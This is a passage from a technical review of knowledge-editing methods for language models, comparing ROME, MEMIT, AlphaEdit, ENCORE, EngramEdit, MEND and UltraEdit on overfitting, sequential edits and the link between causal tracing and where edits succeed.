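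Adding five other facts about the subject supplies such cases. If the edit changes the founder of Microsoft, one of these facts might be that Microsoft's headquarters are in Redmond. Adding the facts improved results on all four overfitting tasks. GPT-4o wrote them in the same format as the same-subject test, so the gain on that test partly reflects direct practice. That explanation fits the improvement on prompts about other subjects less well. Similar additions to the training data also help fine-tuning.

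### Learn the Inference

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy, Learn the Inference, which needs no extra facts. An unedited model can often use a new fact when the prompt states it. So the method puts a sentence such as "Imagine that Microsoft is founded by Steve Jobs" in front of the edit prompt and records how the original model processes the two together. The edited model should then behave the same way without the sentence.

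The search for the target value minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = λ L_subject + β L_output + α L_answer

L_subject compares the two models' internal vectors at the end of the subject's name in a later layer (layer 15 in GPT-J). L_output is the KL divergence between their predictions after the full prompt, and L_answer is the usual loss on the target answer.

L_answer keeps falling as the probability of "Steve Jobs" approaches 100%, whereas L_output gives the search a stopping point. If the original model, given the sentence, assigns "Steve Jobs" 60% and spreads the rest over other continuations, L_output is lowest when the edited model does the same. An ablation supports this explanation. Without L_output, the results fell back to about the level of ordinary ROME, even with L_subject still in place. Removing L_subject did less harm.

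The table compares both direct edits in GPT-J, with and without the method. The first column shows the success rate on reworded prompts, and the others show the average probability of the target answer on prompts where that answer is wrong.

| Edit to GPT-J | Reworded prompts | Same subject | Two-step | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.3 | 54.2 | 41.0 | 26.1 |
| ROME with Learn the Inference | 96.3 | 10.2 | 11.1 | 8.9 |
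| MEMIT | 95.2 | 33.5 | 25.8 | 18.3 |
| MEMIT with Learn the Inference | 91.0 | 20.0 | 16.4 | 11.0 |

The method lowers scores on reworded prompts by three or four percentage points. With ROME, the correct two-step answer kept nearly all of its probability (17.2% compared with 18.0%), so most of what the method removed was unwanted. But it only partly fixes the overfitting. The correct answer was still more likely than the target on just 28% of same-subject prompts, compared with 80% before editing. The method also works only if the original model uses the new fact when given it in the prompt, and some models still answer from what they learned in training.

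### Stopping the search earlier

A simpler remedy is to end the search sooner. In *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025), Gupta and colleagues compared the probabilities that models assign to edited facts and to facts learned in training. On CounterFact prompts, Llama 3 8B assigned the correct answer an average probability of 0.49. After single edits with EMMET, which is essentially ROME when editing one fact, it assigned the target answer an average of 0.99. The average was 0.77 with MEMIT and 0.75 with AlphaEdit.

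Their remedy stops the search once the target answer is the model's most probable output after every prefixed copy of the edit prompt. With early stopping, the average probability in Llama 3 8B fell to 0.61 for EMMET, 0.41 for MEMIT and 0.33 for AlphaEdit. Edits also took 61–76% less time.

Gupta and colleagues then made 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100 and tested all of them at the end. In Llama 3 8B, early stopping raised AlphaEdit's efficacy from 72.7% to 88.4% and its generalisation from 63.4% to 82.1%. This helps because each batch disturbs the facts that earlier batches inserted, and early stopping makes each change smaller, which disturbs them less.

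Early stopping did not help in every case. With MEMIT in GPT-2 XL, it lowered the average probability of edited facts to 0.14, below the 0.39 for known facts. After 10,000 edits, efficacy fell from 94.0% to 91.4% and generalisation from 79.9% to 73.7%. This is probably because the stopping rule checks whether the target value itself produces the answer, but MEMIT writes only part of the way to that value, so a target that is only just strong enough becomes too weak.

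### Growing weights over thousands of edits

Overconfident target values are only one cause of trouble in sequential editing. Gupta and colleagues also measured the norms of the edited matrices, which in Llama 3 8B are the down-projections of layers 4 to 8. These norms grew throughout the 10,000 edits, doubling with AlphaEdit and increasing more than tenfold with MEMIT, while the norms of the matrices in other layers stayed the same.

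A transformer adds up the outputs of its layers, so a few outputs much larger than the rest dominate the sum. In the unedited model, the outputs of layer 8's MLP made up about 1% of the total norm of all attention and MLP outputs. That share rose to 7% after the AlphaEdit edits and to almost 40% after the MEMIT edits. With MEMIT, the five edited layers together accounted for 85%. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking". The edited layers can override the others, which helps the model produce the new answers but obscures information it needs for other tasks.

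To test this explanation, they added a penalty on the size of the weight change to MEMIT's objective. The solution is still a closed form:

ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + λₙI)⁻¹

The only new term is λₙI, a multiple of the identity matrix. For a single fact, a very large λₙ would turn the update towards the plain gradient direction, k*ᵀ. A moderate value probably helps because the inverse of C₀ strongly amplifies directions that are rare in the sampled text, and λₙI limits this amplification. AlphaEdit's formula already includes an identity term, which may be why the penalty improved AlphaEdit much less.

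ENCORE combines this penalty with early stopping. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B after 10,000 edits. As before, low fluency means repetitive text.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 373 |
| MEMIT with early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 561 |
| MEMIT with norm penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 | 367 |
| ENCORE (both) | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 | 524 |

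Ordinary MEMIT ends up at chance level. The norm penalty restores most of the edits but leaves the model's writing as repetitive as before. Early stopping removes much of that repetition. ENCORE also preserved the model's average score on six tests of general ability, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. However, a locality score of 60% means that the model favours the wrong answer on about two in five prompts about neighbouring subjects.

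Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, propose another mechanism, which can operate after a single edit. They trained a two-layer transformer on an artificial world of 2,048 entities arranged in circles, with relations such as "two places clockwise". The model's internal vectors for the entities formed matching rings. When they used ROME to change one fact, the vectors of other entities shifted too, and sometimes the whole ring broke up. Edits that moved an entity further around its circle caused more distortion. They saw similar effects with the days of the week in pretrained Llama and Mamba models. Most real facts don't form such regular shapes, so this is still a hypothesis about why large models lose abilities after editing.

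### Choosing a better target value

Several papers from 2026 examine the mismatch between the target value and what the formula writes. For a single fact, MEMIT moves the layer only q/(1 + q) of the way to the target, where q depends on the fact's key. In *MetaKE*, Liu, Gao and Wu (2026) found that q varies widely between facts, with a 95th percentile about 49 times the 5th on zsRE and four to five times the 5th on CounterFact. If q is 4 for one fact and 0.1 for another, the layer makes 80% of the planned change for the first and 9% for the second. The search doesn't account for this difference, so the same settings may be too strong for one fact and too weak for another.

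MetaKE searches for the target value by making a trial edit to the last of the layers, measuring the loss of the resulting model, and adjusting the value before trying again. After 2,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B, its generalisation score was 92.5%, compared with 88.4% for AlphaEdit. When Liu and colleagues kept the trial edits but stopped their gradient from reaching the target value, MetaKE's score fell to 88.2%. They also tracked general abilities over 3,000 sequential edits. MEMIT's scores collapsed, in some tests to nearly zero, while AlphaEdit's were much steadier and MetaKE's stayed almost flat.

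In *DOW-KE*, Chen and colleagues measured the shortfall across all the edited layers. With AlphaEdit in Llama 3 8B, about a third of the planned change was still missing after the last layer. Each layer made only about half of its assigned change, and later layers weakened and distorted the result. Existing methods compensate by choosing stronger targets than they need. Scaling up the whole update to close the gap improved efficacy and generalisation but hurt locality. The best combined score came from making the update 10% smaller, which suggests that many targets are stronger than the answer requires, even though the layers don't reach them.

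A third approach removes parts of the target value that the answer doesn't need. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, add an L1 penalty to the search, λ₁‖v* − Wk*‖₁, which pushes small entries of the residual towards zero and leaves the large ones mostly alone. Their reasoning starts from how two edits a and b interact. If each has the form ΔW = r uᵀ, where r is the residual and uᵀ the row vector that the formula computes from the key, the overlap between them is

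⟨ΔW_a, ΔW_b⟩ = (r_a · r_b)(u_a · u_b)

Residuals with fewer large entries should overlap less. In Qwen2.5 7B, the penalty cut the average size of r_a · r_b from 541 to 251. The loss on the target answer rose only from 0.0152 to 0.0161, and both values correspond to a probability of about 98%. After 2,000 MEMIT edits in one batch, the edited model's top prediction on locality prompts matched the original model's 70.0% of the time with the penalty, compared with 41.9% without it. Generalisation stayed about the same.

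The step size of the search also affects overfitting. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* notes that many direct editing methods inherited a learning rate of 0.5 from ROME and MEMIT, along with a rule that shrinks the result if it becomes too long. These settings produced target vectors unlike any that the unedited model normally forms. Lowering the rate to 0.01 and allowing 100 steps instead of 25 brought the vectors back into the normal range. On EVOKE with Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT with only this change overfit less than MEMIT with Learn the Inference, and had higher success on the edit prompt. AlphaEdit's default rate is 0.5 for GPT-J but 0.01 for Llama 3, according to *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026). That paper's own method searches for the target values of several related facts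 together so that it can coordinate them.

Apart from the learning-rate experiment, the main evidence for these 2026 methods comes from the usual tests of efficacy, generalisation and locality. The main scores for MetaKE, DOW-KE and the L1 penalty don't measure unwanted changes to other facts about the same subject, though the methods may well reduce them.

### Is a high probability harmful in itself?

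One could object that giving the new answer a probability of 99% is exactly what the edit was meant to do. The comparison with learned facts is also less telling than it looks, because a model may give the answer to a learned fact a probability of only 49% when "a" or "the" could also come next. So the gap between 99% and 49% shows that edited facts differ from learned ones, but not that the difference does damage.

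Results with the L1 penalty support this objection. The penalty left the target answer's probability at about 98% and still greatly improved locality, so near-certainty on the edit prompt doesn't have to cause spill-over. This also makes it unclear why early stopping helps. Ending the search sooner lowers the answer's probability, but it also tends to produce a smaller residual and therefore a smaller change to the weights, which could account for most of the improvement.

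The objection is much weaker against EVOKE, which measures the target answer's probability on prompts where that answer is wrong. If a model names Philadelphia as Spike Hughes's profession, it has lost a fact the edit should not have changed. Text-completion scores may not reliably predict what a model will say in conversation, however. In chat, Qwen3.5 9B often reasoned correctly from a fact inserted with ROME. It averaged 66 out of 100 for factual accuracy on two-step questions, although the completion test had shown overfitting on 30% of them. The chat test didn't include same-subject questions, where the target answer had beaten the correct one on 67% of prompts.

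## Whether the edit must be made where the fact is stored

ROME edits layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, at the last token of the subject's name, because Meng and colleagues concluded that the model recalls facts near that point. Their evidence came from causal tracing, an experiment that measures how much each internal vector contributes to a correct answer. Later work found that tracing a fact barely helps in choosing which layer to edit. Direct edits still work, but this finding weakens the original explanation of why they do.

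### How causal tracing works

Causal tracing starts from a fact that the model knows, such as that "The Space Needle is in downtown" continues with "Seattle". The program runs the model on this prompt three times:

1. **Clean run.** The model reads the prompt normally, and the program records the vector at every token and layer.
2. **Corrupted run.** The program adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The model can no longer tell what the subject is, so the probability of "Seattle" falls.
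3. **Restored run.** The program adds noise again, but at one token and one layer it puts back the vector from the clean run. The later layers continue from there. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored vector carried information that the answer depends on.

Two differences in the probability of the correct answer o summarise the result:

total effect = P_clean[o] − P_corrupted[o]

indirect effect = P_restored[o] − P_corrupted[o]

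The program repeats the third run for every token and layer, which gives a map of indirect effects across the model.

Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the layer 15 vector at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. Restoring last-layer vectors at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected, since the model makes its prediction from them.

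They then restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. At the subject's last token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP outputs and 1.6 for attention outputs. Next, they restored a vector at that token while holding the MLP outputs there at their corrupted values. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers no longer helped, but restoring one in the higher layers worked about as well as before. The effect of the lowest layers' vectors therefore seems to depend on the middle MLP layers. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values did not produce this pattern.

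From this they inferred the account of recall behind ROME, in which middle MLP layers supply the subject's properties and later attention passes them on. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well. They took ROME's results as confirmation, because its edits generalised best at layer 18, within the range that tracing had identified. But the tracing and editing results were both averages over many facts.

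### Tracing and edit success, fact by fact

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, an edit to that fact should work better at layers where the tracing effect is larger. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this holds for individual facts.

They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly and traced each one. Then they edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers, starting from the original model every time. They measured success as the share of the possible rise in the target answer's probability:

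(P_after[o*] − P_before[o*]) / (1 − P_before[o*])

They also expressed the tracing effect as the fraction of the probability lost to noise that came back when they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers. In one example, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If the restoration raised it to about 46%, the tracing effect would be 0.5.

Tracing pointed to layers 1–3 or 16–20 of GPT-J for many facts, outside layers 4–9, which ROME and MEMIT usually edit. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits worked slightly less well where tracing suggested the fact was stored. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

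Hase and colleagues then used regressions to measure how much of the variance in success each factor explained. The table gives the percentages for each editing method.

| Edit to GPT-J | Tracing effect alone | Choice of layer alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 1.6 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| MEMIT, five layers | 2.4 | 67.7 | 67.8 |
| Norm-bounded fine-tuning, one layer | 6.2 | 75.6 | 75.8 |
| Norm-bounded fine-tuning, five layers | 5.5 | 77.5 | 77.7 |

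Tracing adds 0.1 points to what the choice of layer already explains with ROME, and 0.2 points with fine-tuning using Adam. The gain is small for both methods, so the result isn't limited to direct edits.

But most of the variance behind the 94.7% figure probably comes from failures at the last layer, since ROME's average success was above 96% at every other layer tested. That leaves little variation among the other layers for tracing to predict. Reworded prompts are a better test. There, the choice of layer explained 27.9% of the variance in ROME's scores, and adding tracing raised this to 30.3%. For fine-tuning on one layer, the figures were 6.1% and 6.3%. On these prompts, tracing still adds little, and the choice of layer leaves most of the variance unexplained.

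The main result also held in GPT-2 XL, on zsRE, and when facts were located by setting activations to zero instead of adding noise. The result could arise because most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit changes part of them, so Hase and colleagues looked separately at 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Tracing added only 0.2 points for these facts.

The study also included tasks that might be more closely connected to storage. Tracing added at most 0.3 points when the task was to erase a fact, although knowing a fact's location could be more useful for erasing it than for replacing it. Tracing added the most, up to 3.2 points, when the model was trained to give the true answer despite noise on the subject, a task designed to resemble tracing.

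### What the result refutes

These results are evidence against tracing a fact and then editing wherever its trace peaks. ROME's update formula is unaffected because it requires a key, a target value and the key covariance, but not the location of the old fact. Tracing may also correctly show where information is while the model processes a prompt. Hase and colleagues credit it with drawing attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME works best on average, though they did not test the choice of token fact by fact.

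Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can succeed at a layer that doesn't hold the fact because "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". The layers' outputs add up, so a strong enough addition at one layer can outweigh what several others contribute. This explanation is close to Meng and colleagues' conjecture about the middle layers. But Hase and colleagues also point out that swapping a transformer's layers arbitrarily does great damage, so one would expect it to matter where information enters.

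*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that a ROME edit in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL is roughly equivalent to changing an MLP's activations along a single direction. The researchers found directions along which such a change made a false answer much more likely. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that has no causal connection to the output, or when they replaced the whole MLP activation. They expect such directions to exist in any MLP layer that lies between two components that communicate. If so, a rank-one edit like ROME's should be possible in those layers whether or not they recall the fact.

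Tracing could still be useful for choosing one layer for a whole model, which is how ROME used it, but the evidence varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared average tracing effects with average editing results across blocks of layers. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits also worked well in layers with low tracing effects. *ZeroUnlearn* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 and 3.2, tracing effects at the subject's last token peaked in the lowest layers, but editing those layers damaged the models' general abilities. The researchers edited middle layers instead.

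The trace of a single fact can also change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced three prompts about the Eiffel Tower and found peaks at layers 16, 12 and 20. Three prompts are not a systematic test, but the results make it hard to treat one peak as the place where the fact is stored. Researchers still use tracing to choose layers. For example, *Moir* (2026) selects a block of layers for each model by its total tracing effect, and notes that the peak in Qwen3 moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning.

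### Fine-tuning the layers that look facts up

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, argue that the problem is how researchers locate facts. Causal tracing scores a component by its effect on the final answer, so it can favour components that put an already recalled fact into the right output format. They instead looked for the MLP layers that first add the fact to the subject's vector, and called these layers the fact lookup mechanism.

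They worked with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3 8B. One dataset listed 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup layers, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read an athlete's sport from the model's internal vectors after each layer. The probes' accuracy rose sharply across layers 2–7 in Gemma-7B and 2–8 in the other two models, so they chose the MLPs in those layers. Such probes don't suit CounterFact, because its answers don't fall into a few categories. For that dataset, they identified the components that write the answer directly to the output, then chose the MLPs that most affected the answer through those components.

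All the edits used gradient descent, with the same three-part loss:

L = λ₁ L_injection + λ₂ L_retain + λ₃ L_text

The first term trains the model to give the new answers, the second preserves the other facts in the dataset, and the third preserves predictions on ordinary text. Guo and colleagues varied which weights could change in each run. They compared the lookup MLPs with sets of components chosen by causal tracing, by attribution patching (a faster approximation of causal tracing) and at random, each with the same number of weights. In other runs, they trained all the MLPs or the whole model.

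The choice of weights to edit hardly mattered when the test used the training prompt format, but it mattered more when the question was multiple-choice. After edits that gave 16 or 64 athletes a different sport, models with edited lookup MLPs chose the new sport more often than the others by a margin of over 40%. On CounterFact, they also did best on multiple choice and changed slightly fewer answers about neighbouring subjects. But when the edit reassigned every athlete in one sport to golf, most choices of weights did about equally well.

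A related experiment removed the sport of every basketball player without inserting a new answer. The first two columns of the table show how often the model still gave "basketball", so lower is better. The last column shows accuracy on MMLU, where higher is better.

| Weights trained | Original prompt format (%) | Multiple choice (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 60.2 |
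| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 61.1 |
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 61.3 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 59.5 |

After training on the components chosen by attribution patching, the model never answered "basketball" in the original format but still did on about three-quarters of the multiple-choice questions. It evidently still had the information and retrieved it in a different way when the format changed. Training the lookup MLPs worked far better, though its advantage over training the whole model was much smaller than its advantage over the tracing methods.

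Guo and colleagues also retrained edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the original answers after edits based on causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. Training the whole model or random components was again competitive. Probes could still decode the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of models edited by causal tracing, but this comparison somewhat favours the lookup edits because probes were also used to choose the lookup layers.

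### Whether the two findings conflict

The findings conflict less than their titles. Guo and colleagues agree that causal tracing is a poor guide to where to edit, and found that selecting weights by their effect on the output often did no better than training the whole model. Hase and colleagues mainly measured success on the edit prompt, where Guo and colleagues also found that the choice of weights made little difference. In Guo and colleagues' study, the choice mattered most for multiple choice and retraining, which Hase and colleagues did not test. Yang and colleagues found a similar split between efficacy and generalisation in a layer-by-layer sweep of LLaMA-3 8B.

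"Location" also means something different in each study. Hase and colleagues asked whether differences between facts predict where to edit each one. Guo and colleagues looked for a stage of processing that many facts share, and edited the same MLPs for a group of facts. A model could have such a stage without keeping each fact in its own layer. Even the practical advice is similar. Hase and colleagues recommend ignoring the trace and always editing an early-to-middle MLP layer, which is roughly where the lookup MLPs are and where Meng and colleagues had placed recall.

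It remains unclear how much of the benefit comes from the edited MLPs' role in looking up facts. Early MLP layers might be good places to edit for some other reason, and a comparison with MLPs chosen at random from the whole model doesn't rule that out. A more direct test would compare the lookup MLPs with other early layers, and check whether the lookup analysis of one fact predicts the best layer to edit for that fact.

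### What a successful edit shows about location

Researchers also often reason in the other direction, concluding that a component held a behaviour because changing the component changed the behaviour as intended. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, built a case where this reasoning fails. The case concerns truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads, rather than the recall of single facts.

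Wang and Veitch started from an existing method that uses probes to find the 16 heads whose activations best separate true answers from false ones, then adds a fixed vector to each head's output. When they did this at 16 random heads instead, it worked much less well and often had no noticeable effect. This looks like good evidence that the chosen heads encode truthfulness.

They then used gradient descent to find the best edit at each set of heads, training on pairs of true and false answers. The best edit at the chosen heads worked about as well as fine-tuning without any restriction on heads, but the best edits at random sets of 16 heads often worked equally well. Of 24 individual heads picked at random, five worked as well as full fine-tuning when edited alone, and none of those five had scored highly with the probes. So the chosen heads had looked special mainly because the first editing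 method suited them, and they kept a slight advantage only on multiple-choice scores.

The argument applies fairly well to ROME, although truthfulness is a much broader behaviour than one fact. When ROME's search finds a target value that works, we learn that the layer's output can control the answer, but not that the layer stored the old one. Meng and colleagues compared several locations, as did Guo and colleagues. Such comparisons are better evidence than a single success, but differences between locations may still depend on how well the training method suits each one.

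### A model with an explicit memory

Some recent models have a separate memory whose entries the designers can look up, so an editor has less need to infer where to write. In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) edited one such model, LongCat-Flash-Lite. Of its 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion are in a table of vectors for short token sequences called n-grams. At each position, the model looks up the sequences of two, three and four tokens that end there, averages their vectors with the current token's vector, and passes the result to the transformer. In a similar model, DeepSeek Engram, switching off the memory hurt factual knowledge much more than the ability to use information in the prompt.

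The simplest edit is to fine-tune this memory by gradient descent. Cai and colleagues tested two versions. One changes only the vectors looked up at the last token of the subject's name, and the other changes those looked up at every token of the edit prompt. Their own method, EngramEdit, works more like MEMIT:

1. The model writes four paraphrases of the edit prompt.
2. Gradient descent finds one change to the memory's output at the subject's last token that makes the target answer likely across all the wordings.
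3. A formula divides this change among the n-gram vectors involved.

The formula is

U = (AᵀA + Λ)⁻¹AᵀB

Each row of A represents one wording, with a 1 for each n-gram in that wording and a 0 for every other n-gram. B contains the wanted changes, and U contains the resulting changes to the n-gram vectors. Λ is a diagonal matrix of penalties, which are larger for short or common n-grams because other text is more likely to use them. The formula is MEMIT's in transposed form, with the rows of A as the keys and Λ in place of the key covariance.

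The table shows results after 2,000 edits in batches of 100. EngramEdit uses paraphrases, so Cai and colleagues also ran all three methods with and without the same four paraphrases.

| Edit to the memory | Paraphrases | CounterFact: efficacy | CounterFact: generalisation | CounterFact: locality | zsRE: efficacy | zsRE: generalisation | zsRE: locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 | 36.9 | 36.5 | 41.6 |
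| Fine-tuning, subject's last token | No | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 | 66.9 | 56.5 | 36.9 |
| Fine-tuning, subject's last token | Yes | 99.0 | 90.7 | 85.0 | 67.2 | 64.2 | 37.7 |
| Fine-tuning, all tokens | No | 93.9 | 40.7 | 66.6 | 62.8 | 51.3 | 33.7 |
| Fine-tuning, all tokens | Yes | 93.8 | 63.2 | 63.6 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 31.9 |
| EngramEdit | No | 99.5 | 75.0 | 85.6 | 95.1 | 83.4 | 38.5 |
| EngramEdit | Yes | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 | 97.3 | 93.7 | 38.3 |

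On CounterFact, gradient descent keeps locality near its original level if it changes only the memory at the subject's last token. Ordinary fine-tuning of an MLP layer in the same model lowers locality to 43.8%. Fine-tuning the memory at all tokens does more damage than the subject-only version, probably because its changes also apply at the words that express the relation, as they do in ordinary fine-tuning. But the subject-only version also stores a separate change for each exact n-gram, while the all-token version changes the original table, where different n-grams can share entries.

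Much of EngramEdit's advantage on CounterFact comes from the paraphrases. Fine-tuning at the subject scores 38 points below the full method on generalisation without paraphrases, and about 6 points below with them. A reworded prompt may put different words before the subject's name, so that the model looks up n-grams the original edit never changed. About 2% of the reworded test prompts used none of the n-grams changed for their fact, and these prompts accounted for half of EngramEdit's failures on reworded prompts.

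On zsRE, the update itself matters more. With the same paraphrases, fine-tuning at the subject reaches 67.2% efficacy and EngramEdit reaches 97.3%, so the method of writing still makes a large difference even when the place to write is known. Conflicts between wordings that share n-grams may partly explain the gap. When Cai and colleagues calculated the changes for each wording separately, EngramEdit's efficacy fell to 57.4%.

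They also checked whether the edited model uses the new entries. On CounterFact, the edit succeeded on 5,850 prompts. Switching off the changes for the fact being tested, which averaged fewer than five n-grams, made the edit fail on 5,228 of those prompts. Switching off the same number of unrelated changes caused no failures. This is much stronger evidence of where the new answer is stored than a successful edit alone, but it doesn't show that the old answer was in the same entries.

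Knowing where a fact is stored doesn't rule out the overfitting seen with ROME either, because the n-grams that end a subject's name can also appear in questions about the subject's other facts. The locality tests here don't cover those questions.

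## Ways to make gradient edits more reliable

Choosing a better layer doesn't make fine-tuning reliable, because the loss on a single prompt doesn't determine what the new answer should depend on. Limiting how far each weight may move hasn't solved this either. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports one test in which norm-bounded fine-tuning got 21% of reworded prompts right, compared with 36% for a direct edit with the same efficacy. Newer methods change the training examples, how the gradient is used, the order of training or the loss itself.

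### More examples in the training data

One fix is to add training examples that supply the missing information. Gangadhar and Stratos did this for 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, adding one change at a time. They started by training on whole sentences, such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine", with the loss computed on every word. Part of the gradient then trains the model to predict the prompt, which the edit doesn't require, so their first change was to compute the loss only on the answer tokens.

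They then added 15 copies of each edit prompt, with random text that the unedited model had generated in front. They also added 20 random facts per edit from a separate part of the dataset, which brought the training set to 360,000 items. They trained with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and learns a low-rank addition to them. The last column of the table gives the fluency score.

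| Training on 10,000 edits to GPT-J | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622 |
| Whole sentences | 79.6 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 626 |
| Answer tokens only | 97.1 | 62.1 | 34.7 | 564 |
| With prefixed copies | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.0 | 551 |
| With prefixed copies and other facts | 98.8 | 93.6 | 72.0 | 352 |
| MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 620 |

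The answer-only loss mainly improved efficacy, the prefixed copies mainly improved generalisation, and the other facts mainly improved locality. The final version matches MEMIT on all three tests, but it generates very repetitive text. Adding a small loss on Wikipedia text restored fluency to 609 and lowered the combined score only from 86.5 to 84.8. Training only layers 3–5, without LoRA, also helped, raising generalisation to 96.8% and locality to 80.2%.

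Some of the gain in locality again comes from direct practice, and the extra facts may not all be true. One of the two printed examples places Alaska's Haines Borough in Nevada. If many of the facts are wrong, the examples may help more by teaching the model that different subjects need different answers than by preserving its old knowledge.

### A network that rewrites the gradient

The raw gradient shows how to change the weights to make the new answer more probable, but it doesn't account for the effect on other prompts. MEND, the method from *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), trains a second network to turn this gradient into a better weight change, as De Cao and colleagues had done before. The gradient's size makes this difficult. For one down-projection matrix in GPT-2 XL, the gradient has about 10 million entries, so even a single linear layer mapping it to a weight change of the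 same size would need about 10¹⁴ weights.

MEND avoids this by using the gradient's structure. Each token contributes an outer product δkᵀ to the gradient, so MEND's network needs only the key k and the error signal δ, which together contain 8,000 numbers. The network returns altered versions of both, and their outer product becomes that token's part of the edit. *HiEdit* (2026) describes the saving for a square matrix with d rows as learning a map from d numbers to d numbers instead of from d² to d².

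The second network learns from many practice edits. According to *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), its loss is

L = 0.1 L_edit + L_locality

L_edit is the usual loss on the new answer, measured after the edit. L_locality measures how much the edit changes the model's behaviour on a randomly sampled input. The network can therefore learn to suppress parts of the gradient that usually do damage. But a random input is rarely about a neighbouring subject, which may be one reason MEND did badly on CounterFact's locality test in 2022.

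Once trained, MEND is fast. Meng and colleagues used it to make 10,000 updates to GPT-J in 98 seconds, compared with 12.3 hours for ROME. But the updates had almost no effect, raising efficacy on CounterFact only from 15.2% in the unedited model to 15.7%. MEND had added up the gradients of all 10,000 edits and transformed them together.

Making the edits in sequence causes a different problem, because the second network stays fixed while the model it edits keeps changing. A later method, RLEdit, uses reinforcement learning to train the network on whole sequences of edits. After 20,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B, RLEdit's efficacy was 91%, while MEND's was zero.

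### Normalised gradients and a regression

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, dispense with the second network. For each fact, their method takes the key k_i at the position where the model predicts the answer, and the error signal δ_i at the same position. It then computes the edit in three steps:

1. **Normalise.** From each entry of k_i and δ_i, subtract its running average over all edits so far, then divide by its running standard deviation. Call the results k̃_i and δ̃_i.
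2. **Set the wanted change.** The layer's output for fact i should change by r_i = −η‖k̃_i‖² δ̃_i, where η is a step size.
3. **Solve for the weights.** Find the ΔW that minimises Σ_i ‖ΔW k_i − r_i‖² + ‖ΔW‖².

The second step is the "shift" that Katz and colleagues derived for a plain gradient step, but with normalised vectors. The third step is a ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the size of the solution. It has a closed form:

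ΔW = R Kᵀ (K Kᵀ + I)⁻¹

The columns of K are the keys, and the columns of R are the wanted changes. This is MEMIT's formula with the identity matrix in place of the key covariance, and gradients in place of the residuals that MEMIT finds by a search. UltraEdit therefore belongs to both families, because it gets the wanted changes from one backward pass and the weight update from a formula. The regression also corrects for overlap between keys in a batch, so each key gets roughly its own change. In a plain gradient step, every fact whose key resembles Curie's adds its own error signal to the output for Curie's key.

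Gu and colleagues argue that the formula can leave out the key covariance because normalisation makes it close to the identity matrix. This argument is weak because the regression uses the original keys, not the normalised ones. Dividing each entry by its standard deviation also leaves the correlations between entries in place, and the normalisation statistics come from edit prompts, not from the ordinary text that MEMIT tries to protect.

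UltraEdit doesn't require the user to mark which words name the subject, but its edits aren't restricted to the end of the name as ROME's are, so it should damage facts about neighbouring subjects, as ordinary fine-tuning does. When Jeong and colleagues used UltraEdit to make 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, the model kept only 6.4% of its original predictions on the locality prompts.

Its efficacy scores vary a lot between papers. On zsRE with Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues report 90.1% after 20,000 edits, while Jeong and colleagues report 63.5% after only 3,000. Yang and colleagues report 34.9% after 3,000 edits, but they had the model generate the whole answer itself. The usual test, called teacher forcing, gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer, which makes the rest easier to predict.

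### Why normalised edits stay stable

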